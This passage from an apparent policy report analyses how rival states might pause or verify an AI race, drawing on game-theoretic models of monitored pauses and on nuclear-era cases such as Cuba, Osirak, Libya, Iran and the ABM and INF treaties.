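If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), the states are in a trust dilemma in the first two rows. In the third row, the leader pauses whatever happens, and the laggard races to overtake it. At C = 1 both states race in every row, and at C = 10 both pause.

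This affects A's choice of target. A leader that is far ahead may be willing to stop without pressure, but a laggard that sees a chance to pass it won't stop just because the leader does. The laggard needs a threat, a share of the benefits or better evidence of the danger. Reducing the winner's advantage makes both states more willing to stop. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C is above 0.8, instead of 1.6.

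The result depends heavily on what "pause" means. In this model a state that pauses stays in the contest, so if two equal states both pause, each still has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to disabling a system. If a lasting stop were worth 0.25 to each state, instead of the 0.5 it expects from a safe contest, C would have to be at least 3.6 for equal states to stop.

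Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10 per cent or more. They think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These indicate concern, but they do not show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against victory. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

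### How long a pause could last

Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as a single decision, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two states could sustain one when either might secretly resume. In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, each state either pauses or secretly advances. A state that discovers in time that the other is advancing can restart its own programme.

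Both states have the same payoffs in the main example:

| Outcome for a state | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Monitoring can change that only if it exposes a breakout within the response window, the time a state has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. In Gan's model, the leader's response window is the time a cheating follower would need to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

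In the example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

The window shrinks even if both states comply. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. Whether the pause can continue then depends on two conditions.

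1. **Deterrence.** A cheat gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not, while compliance pays 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. If monitoring would expose a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months long, m must be at least 0.383/w.
2. **Participation.** Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each state 27m. Neither state will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

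Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

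By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each state with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, even though the visible gap between the two states has not changed. In Powell's commitment problem, both sides could see the shift in power coming. Here the problem builds up in the chips that neither side is using for frontier research.

Gan also shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes:

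| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

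Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and so worth more to both states. The table also suggests a reason for the agreement to cover chips as well as training runs. If neither state could add chips, growing computing power would no longer shorten the follower's catch-up time during the pause.

The dates are illustrative. Some inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risk of letting a rival look inside. Monitoring can make a pause possible, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium even under a monitored agreement, because a state that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

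At the minimum level of monitoring that satisfies the deterrence condition, a state has no incentive to cheat, but if it cheated anyway it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government worried about a reckless rival would therefore want much more monitoring.

Gan counts the leader's position as lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen system. But in the same calibration, a follower that starts cheating on the first day passes the leader and still doesn't reach the final milestone first. The pause ends on schedule, and the leader gets there first, at month 39.6. That breakout would not be decisive if only the final milestone mattered.

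The agreement also relies on the leader's threat to restart if the follower cheats, and a very dangerous race makes that threat hard to believe. A leader that catches the follower cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But those payoffs assume lower risks than Gan's simulation does, where racing brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause only 2.3 per cent. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

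### Agreements, clashes and missing measurements

In all four models, two rational governments can end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Tan and Roussel et al. agree that restraint becomes easier when the loser keeps more of the benefits. This supports the earlier argument that an assurance can be as effective as a bigger threat.

The clearest disagreement is about whether more danger makes states more careful.

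| Model | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|
| Tan | None, or a faster race if each state thinks its own system is safer |
| Katzke and Futerman | Makes mutual restraint more attractive than winning |
| Roussel and colleagues | Makes states pause once the cost of catastrophe passes their thresholds |
| Gan | Raises the value of a pause, but can make the threat to restart unbelievable |

The first three results are compatible. Fear of catastrophe gives a state a strong reason to stop if it thinks its rival might stop too, but not if it is sure the rival will deploy and that it can't prevent the catastrophe. That gives A another reason to pause its own project before it warns B. Gan's result complicates this, because a leading state that has paused and is terrified of racing may have no credible way to respond if its rival cheats.

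The models also differ on transparency. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification, as does Gan. Tan agrees that it would calm the early stages of a race, but expects a sprint near the end, when a state that can see its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium more stable, though they have not modelled this. A monitoring system might therefore work better if it revealed whether a state is complying rather than how close it is to success.

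Near-equality between the rivals also has mixed effects. Gan finds that near equals have less time to respond to a breakout. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states can sustain a mutual pause at a lower level of catastrophic harm than unequal ones, but mutual racing also stays stable up to a much higher level. Equals would therefore find a pause easier to justify, but they could also fall back into racing more easily.

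None of the four models lets a state attack its rival's project, though Katzke and Futerman count the risk of war among the dangers of racing. The signalling game in *Demonstrating Restraint* lets the weaker state start a preventive conflict, but it includes no pause for the states to monitor. A model of the case of A and B would need to combine threats, assurances and monitoring.

Analysts could estimate some of the inputs to formal models. They can track the growth of computing power, and the time between comparable AI models from different countries gives a rough idea of how quickly a follower catches up. Trial inspections could show how often monitors would find a hidden training run and what the monitoring would cost.

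Nobody has measured how much a government values winning, how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, or how likely it thinks its rival is to stop. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, either. Small errors in these inputs can greatly change a model's predictions. In Gan's example, each state expects half the control if both race. If the leader expected 55 per cent, cooperation would break down at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

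## The record of coercion against weapons programmes

Historical cases can roughly substitute for some of these missing measurements. States have often used military threats to make a rival give something up, and have sometimes bombed a rival's nuclear facilities or come close to doing so. Political scientists have counted both kinds of event.

### How often military threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them, or 41 per cent.

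Full compliance means that the target voluntarily did the main part of what the other state demanded. Sechser records partial compliance separately and distinguishes coercion from brute force. Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the American threat counts as a failure even though a coalition then drove his troops out. Sechser also does not count a threat as successful if the target conceded for other reasons. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but Washington's threat to use force had faded by then, and he does not treat the release as a success.

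His rules exclude much of what state A might try against state B. He leaves out economic pressure, threats made during a war and demands a state only hinted at. He also leaves out demands about policies the target has not yet put into effect, so he would count a demand to stop a training run but not a demand never to start one. More than half of the episodes involved territory, and the data have no separate category for weapons programmes.

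| Threats | Share that won full compliance |
|---|---|
| All 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 60% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 18% |
| All other nuclear pairings | 46% |
| Challenger mobilized troops or made another show of force | 50% |
| No show of force | 13% |

Stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones, which fits Pauly's estimate that powerful states succeed about a third of the time. But Sechser warns that these simple comparisons can't replace an analysis that accounts for other differences between the cases. Strong states may demand more, for example. A state that mobilizes its troops may also care more about the dispute, and the target may be responding to that rather than to the mobilization.

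Nuclear weapons seem to have helped surprisingly little. Nuclear-armed challengers won full compliance from non-nuclear targets in only six of 33 attempts. The challenger plausibly hinted at using nuclear weapons in only one of those six, the Soviet threat against France in the Suez crisis of 1956. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, also finds that nuclear-armed states are no more successful than others. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. They expect better results when the challenger could inflict far more nuclear damage than it would suffer, an advantage A lacks if B can devastate it in return.

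There is little evidence about coercion between equals, since only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target in Sechser's data consist of two major powers. There is also little evidence about deadlines, because leaders prefer to stay flexible and rarely set explicit ones. Schelling's advice that compellence needs a deadline therefore rests on his reasoning, and Sechser regards it as untested.

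### Threats that leave no trace

All these percentages describe only threats that became known. Sechser found news coverage from the time for more than 90 per cent of his cases, so his data probably omit private threats that the target quietly obeyed. They probably also omit weapons programmes that governments never started because they expected an attack.

Suppose 100 governments are considering a weapon that a powerful neighbour opposes. Fifty drop the idea before the neighbour says anything. Thirty begin work and stop after a private warning. The remaining 20 are the most determined, and when the neighbour threatens them in public, six give in. A historian who counted only the public threats would find a success rate of 30 per cent, although 80 other governments had already stopped.

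The neighbour should not get credit for all 80, however. If the first 50 gave up because the weapon was too expensive, threats stopped 36 of the 50 governments that wanted to go ahead. The public record alone can't show whether a government gave up out of fear or because of the expense. Sechser thinks this problem is worse for deterrence, where the target only has to do nothing, than for compellence, where it has to change course.

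States also choose whom to threaten, which can bias the record the other way. In about 85 per cent of the pairs in Sechser's data, the target was a minor power. If challengers avoided strong opponents because they expected to fail, the average overstates A's chances against an equal. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger, so A should not treat 41 per cent as an estimate of its own prospects.

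### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied attacks rather than threats. They collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests diverged. In a 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers.

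Individual decisions fit that last finding less well. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey by Fuhrmann, describes how Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and then called it off at the last minute. India held back partly because officials feared condemnation. The likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. These factors may decide particular cases even if they make little difference on average.

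Attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons are even rarer. Fuhrmann reports that some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese facilities during a border crisis in 1969. Neither attack took place. The only such attack in his survey happened during a war, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed by a wide margin.

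Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 and set back production by a few months. In 1991 the United States bombed many of Iraq's nuclear sites but missed others because it did not know they existed.

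There is little evidence about peacetime strikes. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both programmes were concentrated in one place. Attackers presumably strike when they expect to succeed, so past attacks probably caused longer delays on average than an attack on a dispersed or hidden programme would.

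*Attacking the Atom* also finds that strikes worked best well before the danger was imminent, when they are hardest to justify in international law. A would face the same trade-off if it considered attacking B's data centre. An early attack might be more effective, but A would have less proof that B was building anything dangerous.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal, imposed a naval blockade and prepared for air strikes and an invasion. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, set no deadline there, but Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, came close to setting one in private when he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States needed an answer the next day. Sechser calls this warning the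 most explicit American threat of the crisis.

At the same time, the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. Robert Kennedy also told Dobrynin that American missiles in Turkey would go within a few months, provided Moscow kept that promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove his missiles, and the Americans had taken theirs out of Turkey by the following spring.

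The public promise let Khrushchev claim that he had saved Cuba. The secret one gave him something of comparable military value. Keeping it secret spared Kennedy embarrassment, but it made the outcome more embarrassing for Khrushchev because he couldn't use the promise to defend himself at home. If A secretly agreed to a pause of its own in return for B disabling a system, B's leaders would face the same problem.

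Complying also led to a further dispute, because Washington insisted that Soviet bombers leave Cuba too and kept up the blockade until Khrushchev agreed in November. The no-invasion pledge depended on inspections that Fidel Castro refused to allow, so it never became a formal guarantee. Even so, the United States has not invaded, and the informal assurance has lasted longer than the Soviets had reason to expect.

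The missiles never returned to Cuba, so the narrow demand to remove them was met permanently. But the Soviet Union kept its nuclear arsenal and built many more long-range missiles at home. Giving up one missile location is closer to closing one data centre than to abandoning AI. Kennedy was also lucky that the Americans found the launch sites before they were finished. Sechser notes that the Soviets had hoped to complete them undetected and then present the missiles as an accomplished fact.

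### China in the early 1960s

During that crisis, China was working on its first bomb. The Kennedy administration feared that having the bomb would make China's revolutionary communist government behave more aggressively. According to Fuhrmann, the administration considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action, without success.

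The United States never made a demand of China backed by a threat, and it offered nothing in return for restraint. It therefore did not delay China's nuclear weapons programme, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States accepted the programme partly because the military consequences of an attack looked too serious.

Despite the worst fears, China did not use its bomb to attack its neighbours, and President Nixon went to Beijing less than eight years after the test. Fuhrmann and Kreps think worries about authoritarian states with nuclear weapons tend to be exaggerated. Still, Kennedy could not have known the outcome, and one peaceful outcome doesn't prove the risk was small. It does show that a government can badly misjudge what a rival will do with a new capability, and that mistake would be easy to repeat with an AI system whose abilities are unknown.

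### Iraq, 1981

Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France in the 1970s. It was officially civilian, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it, but Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. According to the website iranians.global, Israel first tried to persuade France and the United States to halt construction, and in 1979 bombed the reactor core while it awaited shipment in a French port, causing only partial damage.

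In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had neither made a demand that Iraq could meet to save the reactor nor promised to leave Iraq alone afterwards, so the attack was brute force rather than coercion.

Many American officials later considered the raid a success. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. After the raid, France also refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count among the indirect benefits of an attack.

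The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer judged the attack much less favourably, finding that it prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. In an article summarized by Harvard's Belfer Center, she concludes that Iraq's effort became far more focused and determined, and that the country was on the threshold of a nuclear capability when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. The raid did force Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was very inefficient.

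How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam had been about to divert plutonium, the delay may have been years. If he had no active weapons programme, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, Israel destroyed a facility that inspectors could visit and faced a hidden programme instead. Iraq shows that an attack can make a rival more determined, but attacks don't always have that effect. After the 2007 attack on its reactor, Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and no comparable effort to rebuild came to light.

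The danger seems greater with AI, because so much of the work is commercial. If A bombed a company's data centre, B's government might take over the project, hide it and give it a military purpose.

### Libya, 2003

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Libya had been under sanctions for years, the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein, and that October American and British intelligence had helped intercept a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In secret talks, the American and British governments offered to end Gaddafi's isolation. *Counterforce Revisited* describes the result as a decision to eliminate the programmes verifiably. Foreign experts removed the nuclear equipment, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions and later restored full diplomatic relations.

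The effort to end Libya's nuclear programme was a nearly complete success on its own terms. Libya gave up the programme and never revived it. It is hard to say how much the threat of force contributed, since Gaddafi had wanted sanctions lifted since before the invasion of Iraq. Libya was also far from having a working bomb, so he was giving up an expensive project that might have failed anyway.

Then, in 2011, Gaddafi's forces tried to crush an uprising. NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and in October rebels captured and killed him. NATO governments could argue that they had acted under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians, and that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. That distinction would do little to reassure another ruler in his position. North Korea's government said that year that disarming Libya had been a way to make it easier to attack.

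Libya is an example of the type-shift problem. The leaders who made the bargain in 2003 may have intended to keep it, but eight years later different leaders in Washington, London and Paris faced a different situation. After 2011, a government asked to give up a weapon had a new reason to raise its estimate of q, the chance of suffering harm despite complying.

### Iran

Iran has faced almost every measure that A might consider. In the table, "delay" means a delay in Iran's ability to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

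| Measure | Demand on Iran | Promise to Iran | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet sabotage, discovered in 2010 | None attached | None | Disputed, since Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges |
| Nuclear deal, 2015 | Limit enrichment and admit inspectors | Relief from sanctions | Time needed rose from two or three months to about a year, by American estimates |
| US withdrawal from the deal, 2018 | Accept a much stricter agreement | Relief from the restored sanctions | None, and Iran later enriched well beyond the deal's limits |
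| Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | End enrichment | Relief from sanctions, under negotiation | From a few months to about two years, by estimates that summer |

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. It is probably the closest precedent for sabotaging an AI training run. Iranian engineers spent months looking for faults in their own equipment. This suited a campaign to obstruct the programme, but it gave Iran no signal that changing its policy would stop the sabotage.

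The 2015 deal with Iran delayed its programme for longer than Stuxnet did, and more measurably, without destroying a building. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was observing the deal's main limits. President Trump still withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits were too weak and would expire. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The coercing side ended the bargain while the target was complying, which is what the target fears in the assurance dilemma.

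Trump tried again in 2025 to negotiate a nuclear deal with Iran, this time with a 60-day deadline. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, just after the deadline expired and two days before the next scheduled round of talks. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Whatever the attackers' reasons, other governments could conclude that negotiating offers little protection from attack.

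Assessments of the damage varied widely. Trump said the sites were "obliterated." An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at only months, the Pentagon later estimated up to two years, and the head of the IAEA thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. The length of the delay depended largely on about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors could no longer account for after Iran restricted their access. The strikes may have destroyed most of the machinery but left Iran with the material it would need first if it tried to build a bomb in secret.

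The legal and security site Lawfare judged that the American strikes had set Iran's programme back and might deter other states from seeking nuclear weapons. It also cited the ceasefire that followed as a sign that the strikes had stabilized the conflict. But war came in 2026, and Iran hit data centres in the Gulf, which shows that the ceasefire had settled the dispute only briefly. The estimates from the summer of 2025 are now out of date as a guide to what remains of the programme.

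Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. But the two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, before the strikes. Fuhrmann and Kreps's doubts about what an attack would achieve have held up better. They expected Iran to spread out its facilities, perhaps hide some, and rely on its own scientists to rebuild.

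### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether AGI could lead states to launch attacks like these. They assume that rapid technical progress continues, identify the variables that create pressure for preventive war, and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion.

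They also find that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's. MAIM usually assumes the opposite, with the laggard sabotaging the leader. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do and might have better weapons, while a laggard would have to act on a guess about an unfinished system.

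The main nuclear precedent is reassuring, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But the United States did not expect the first Soviet bomb to make resistance impossible, whereas some people expect superintelligence to do so.

A rough calculation shows why the risk of attack could be low now and rise quickly later. Before attacking, A's leaders would have to believe that B will soon build a very powerful system, that the system would leave A at B's mercy, that an attack would stop it, and that war would be less bad than living with the system. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 40 per cent chance of forming each belief once they hold the earlier ones. The chance that they hold all four is then under 3 per cent. If a startling demonstration convinces them of the first two, the chance rises to 16 per cent.

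The newsletter Import AI interprets the RAND research to mean that AI makes war more likely if leaders believe in its power, so people who advise governments could increase the danger of an attack by warning leaders about AI. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, because they might then learn the truth in the middle of a crisis. But advisers could at least include in their warnings the evidence on how little past attacks achieved, which bears on the third belief.

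Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war. Covert sabotage like Stuxnet could be much more likely, since a government may hope to deny it and doesn't have to accept a war in advance.

### From reactors to data centres

The greatest difference from the nuclear record is that B can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Of the targets in the five cases, only the Soviet Union in 1962 could do so when another state threatened or attacked it, and that dispute was over missiles in Cuba, not a project in the Soviet homeland. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even enormous advantages from AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. That makes an invasion or a large air campaign an implausible threat for A. Sabotage and limited strikes are more plausible, but they carry a risk of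 escalation that Israel did not face when it bombed Osirak.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. The nuclear record supports him. Kennedy considered attacking China over fears that did not come true, and the Israeli government saw a mortal danger in a reactor that may not yet have been part of a weapons programme.

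The number of targets also differs. Israel had to hit one site in Iraq and one in Syria. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A might not need to hit them all, because only a few data centres may be able to handle the largest training runs. But it would have to know which ones, and the 1991 campaign against Iraq missed sites even though the United States controlled the airspace.

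Data centres running a dangerous AI system could be harder to find than a nuclear plant. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles. Data centres also have more other uses than nuclear plants. Inspections and civilian status did not protect the Osirak reactor, so State B may doubt that opening its data centres to inspectors would make them any safer.

A six-month delay hardly matters to a nuclear programme, which usually takes many years, but in AI it could erase most of the leader's advantage. A strike that nuclear historians would call a modest success could therefore be important. But B could also recover faster if it still had the weights and other chips to run them on.

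The nuclear record may be most useful on the question of supply. Iraq depended on France for its reactor and lost that help after 1981, while Iran could rebuild with its own people and equipment. A state that imports its advanced chips is somewhat like Iraq, because its suppliers might cut it off after an attack or a broken agreement. A state that controls its own chip supply is more like Iran.

The bargains in these cases generally achieved more than the attacks. Cuba lost its missiles, Libya gave up its programme and Iran accepted limits for as long as the deal lasted, whereas bombing Iraq helped to start a secret programme. These are five famous cases, not a random sample, and the bargains may have been possible only because the targets wanted less or feared more. Libya and Iran also show how a coercer can damage its own chances of striking future bargains. This matters for A because B's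 leaders have watched what happened to both countries.

All five cases are also limited because the target wanted the weapon and could control it. No government had to persuade a rival that it might lose control of its own weapon, so the cases offer no direct evidence about the situation in which A's and B's interests overlap most.

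## What nuclear arms control and verification teach

Only one of those five cases, Cuba, ended with both sides removing weapons, and the American half of the bargain was secret. In later treaties the superpowers openly limited or destroyed weapons together, which is closer to what A and B would have to do. Such treaties are unusual, even though an agreed limit could often leave both sides just as safe for less money.

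### Why agreements are rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) trace the rarity of arms control to verification. A state that fears cheating could ask to inspect everything, but its inspectors would then also learn where the other side is weak. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

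In their model, B decides in each period whether to arm in secret. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, which brings B a gain of G. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. B loses R, its reward for keeping the agreement, if it either succeeds or gets caught. Leaving out the model's discount for later periods, B complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k.

For illustration, let R = 12, G = 100 and k = 2. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A has to detect at least 63 per cent of attempts. If the chance is only 5 per cent, detecting 21 per cent is enough. Suppose that monitoring good enough to detect more than half of all attempts would also show A how to attack B successfully. Any detection rate between 21 and 50 per cent then suits both states if the chance of success is 5 per cent, but no rate suits both if it is 10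 per cent, so they reach no agreement even though both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed cheating but nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however fast or tempting cheating was. A could watch closely enough to notice cheating at once, and would then be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result is encouraging for AI, but it assumes that A can respond as quickly under the agreement as without it. If A has shut down its own system, it has to restart it before responding, and in Gan's model that delay made cooperation break down sooner.

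Their historical evidence comes from three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Verifying limits on aircraft would have meant inspecting factories, because a plant that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused such inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

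Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the organization that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, which gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no weapons to hide. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A could make the same mistake if B refused to open a data centre.

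Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is harder to establish, since Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Their third case is the Cold War, where the superpowers had to choose between monitoring from a distance and letting in each other's inspectors.

### 1963: a test ban lost over inspections

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It had once insisted on 12 to 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 it was asking for seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its documentary history of the Kennedy years, he often said more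 than three would amount to spying.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to an inspection site. He also had to clear up a misunderstanding about how many inspections the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed in a conversation held without an interpreter. The Soviets thought Dean had offered two to four, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

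In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three inspections and seven should not be impossible to close. Their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also describes how Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the inspection procedures, while they wanted to settle the procedures first. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments then banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but remained free to test underground.

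Suppose 20 tremors a year look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. Inspecting three at random would find the test 15 per cent of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 35 per cent of the time. Seismology can't determine how much risk of missing a test a government should accept. In *Proving the Negative*, the AI researcher Mark Daley (2026) describes both inspection numbers, three and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

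Khrushchev finally refused all inspections, which suggests that a compromise of five might not have saved the wider ban. But the outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because the governments kept the parts of the ban that did not require inspections and dropped the part that did.

### 1972: staying vulnerable on purpose

Satellites later made more agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman report that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 because by then each side could monitor the other from orbit.

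The 1972 agreements included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. Even a purely defensive weapon can encourage an attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. A shield that can stop 100 missiles is nearly useless against a full attack, but it could stop every missile the victim had left. A state with such a shield might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would have reason to build more missiles or to strike even earlier. By giving up the shield, each superpower left its own cities exposed and gave the other less reason to fear a first strike.

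The American government had other motives too. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons to negotiate (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, doubts that the search for stability fully explains Cold War arms control, which also helped the superpowers contain challenges to their joint dominance. This is mildly good news for A and B, because officials who disagree about the purpose of an AI agreement might still support the same text.

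Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison between missile defences and fortified AI projects has a weakness, because in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each already knew that the other could retaliate. A state's ability to sabotage a rival's training run is secret, and the rival might remove it with a software patch without either side realizing. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, there might be no comparable reason for restraint.

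### 1987: destroying a class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the closest precedent for joint disabling. In 1979 NATO threatened to answer the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles by deploying 572 American missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. In 1981 President Reagan offered to give up the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. The Soviets refused and walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the deployment was about to start. Talks resumed in 1985, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

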